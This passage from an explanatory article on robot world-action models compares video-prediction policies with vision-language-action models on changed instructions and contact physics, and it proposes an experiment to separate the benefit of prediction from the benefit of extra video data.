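Changed instructions are a clearer problem. FastWAM and LingBot-VA almost always ignored requests for a different object in a familiar scene, much as the VLAs did. Predicting video doesn't remove this shortcut, because if the ketchup always went into the basket in a certain scene, the most likely video shows that happening again, whatever the instruction. A forward model like V-JEPA 2-AC is less prone to this because it predicts the effect of a given action instead of what a demonstrator would do next, but someone still has to specify the goal correctly.

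### Appearance and contact

Brooks's objection that video doesn't record touch also applies to prediction, because a model can make convincing videos without representing what matters for contact. Suppose half the opaque mugs in a dataset are full and move 3 centimetres when pushed, while the other half are empty and move 7. If they look the same, a model that minimises squared error will predict 5 centimetres, which is wrong for every mug. A model that samples one possible future may produce a realistic video of either outcome, but it will be wrong half the time.

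Gao and colleagues note that a small push can supply the missing evidence. After seeing the movement, a model that keeps earlier images could infer that the mug is full and revise its next prediction. Touch or force sensors could provide the same information sooner. Ye and colleagues suggest that future WAMs could predict touch and force as well as video.

### Separating prediction from more video

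DreamZero learned to predict something different from the VLAs it beat, but it also learned from more video. Either difference, or both, could explain its advantage.

Fast-WAM comes closer to isolating the effect of prediction because its versions had the same video pretraining and robot data. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that prediction generally helped policies built on ordinary VLMs, so the benefit may not depend on starting from a video generator. Keeping the predictor separate worked better for VLAs that already had large-scale robot training. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that WAMs disturbed other objects less than VLAs did and had internal features more related to the future, but it acknowledges that this association doesn't show that the features caused the better behaviour.

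A fuller test would train three copies of one network. The first would learn to predict later frames in a large video collection. The second would learn to fill in hidden parts of the same frames, shown one at a time in random order. The third would not train on the video. All three would then train on the same robot data. If the second copy beat the third, the gain would come from seeing more images. If the first did better still, the extra gain would come from learning how scenes change over time.

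The choice of test would matter too. Changing the lighting or tablecloth mostly tests whether a policy ignores appearance. A harder test of physical knowledge would be to use mugs that look identical but differ in weight, and count how many pushes each copy of the policy needs before it stops overshooting the coaster.
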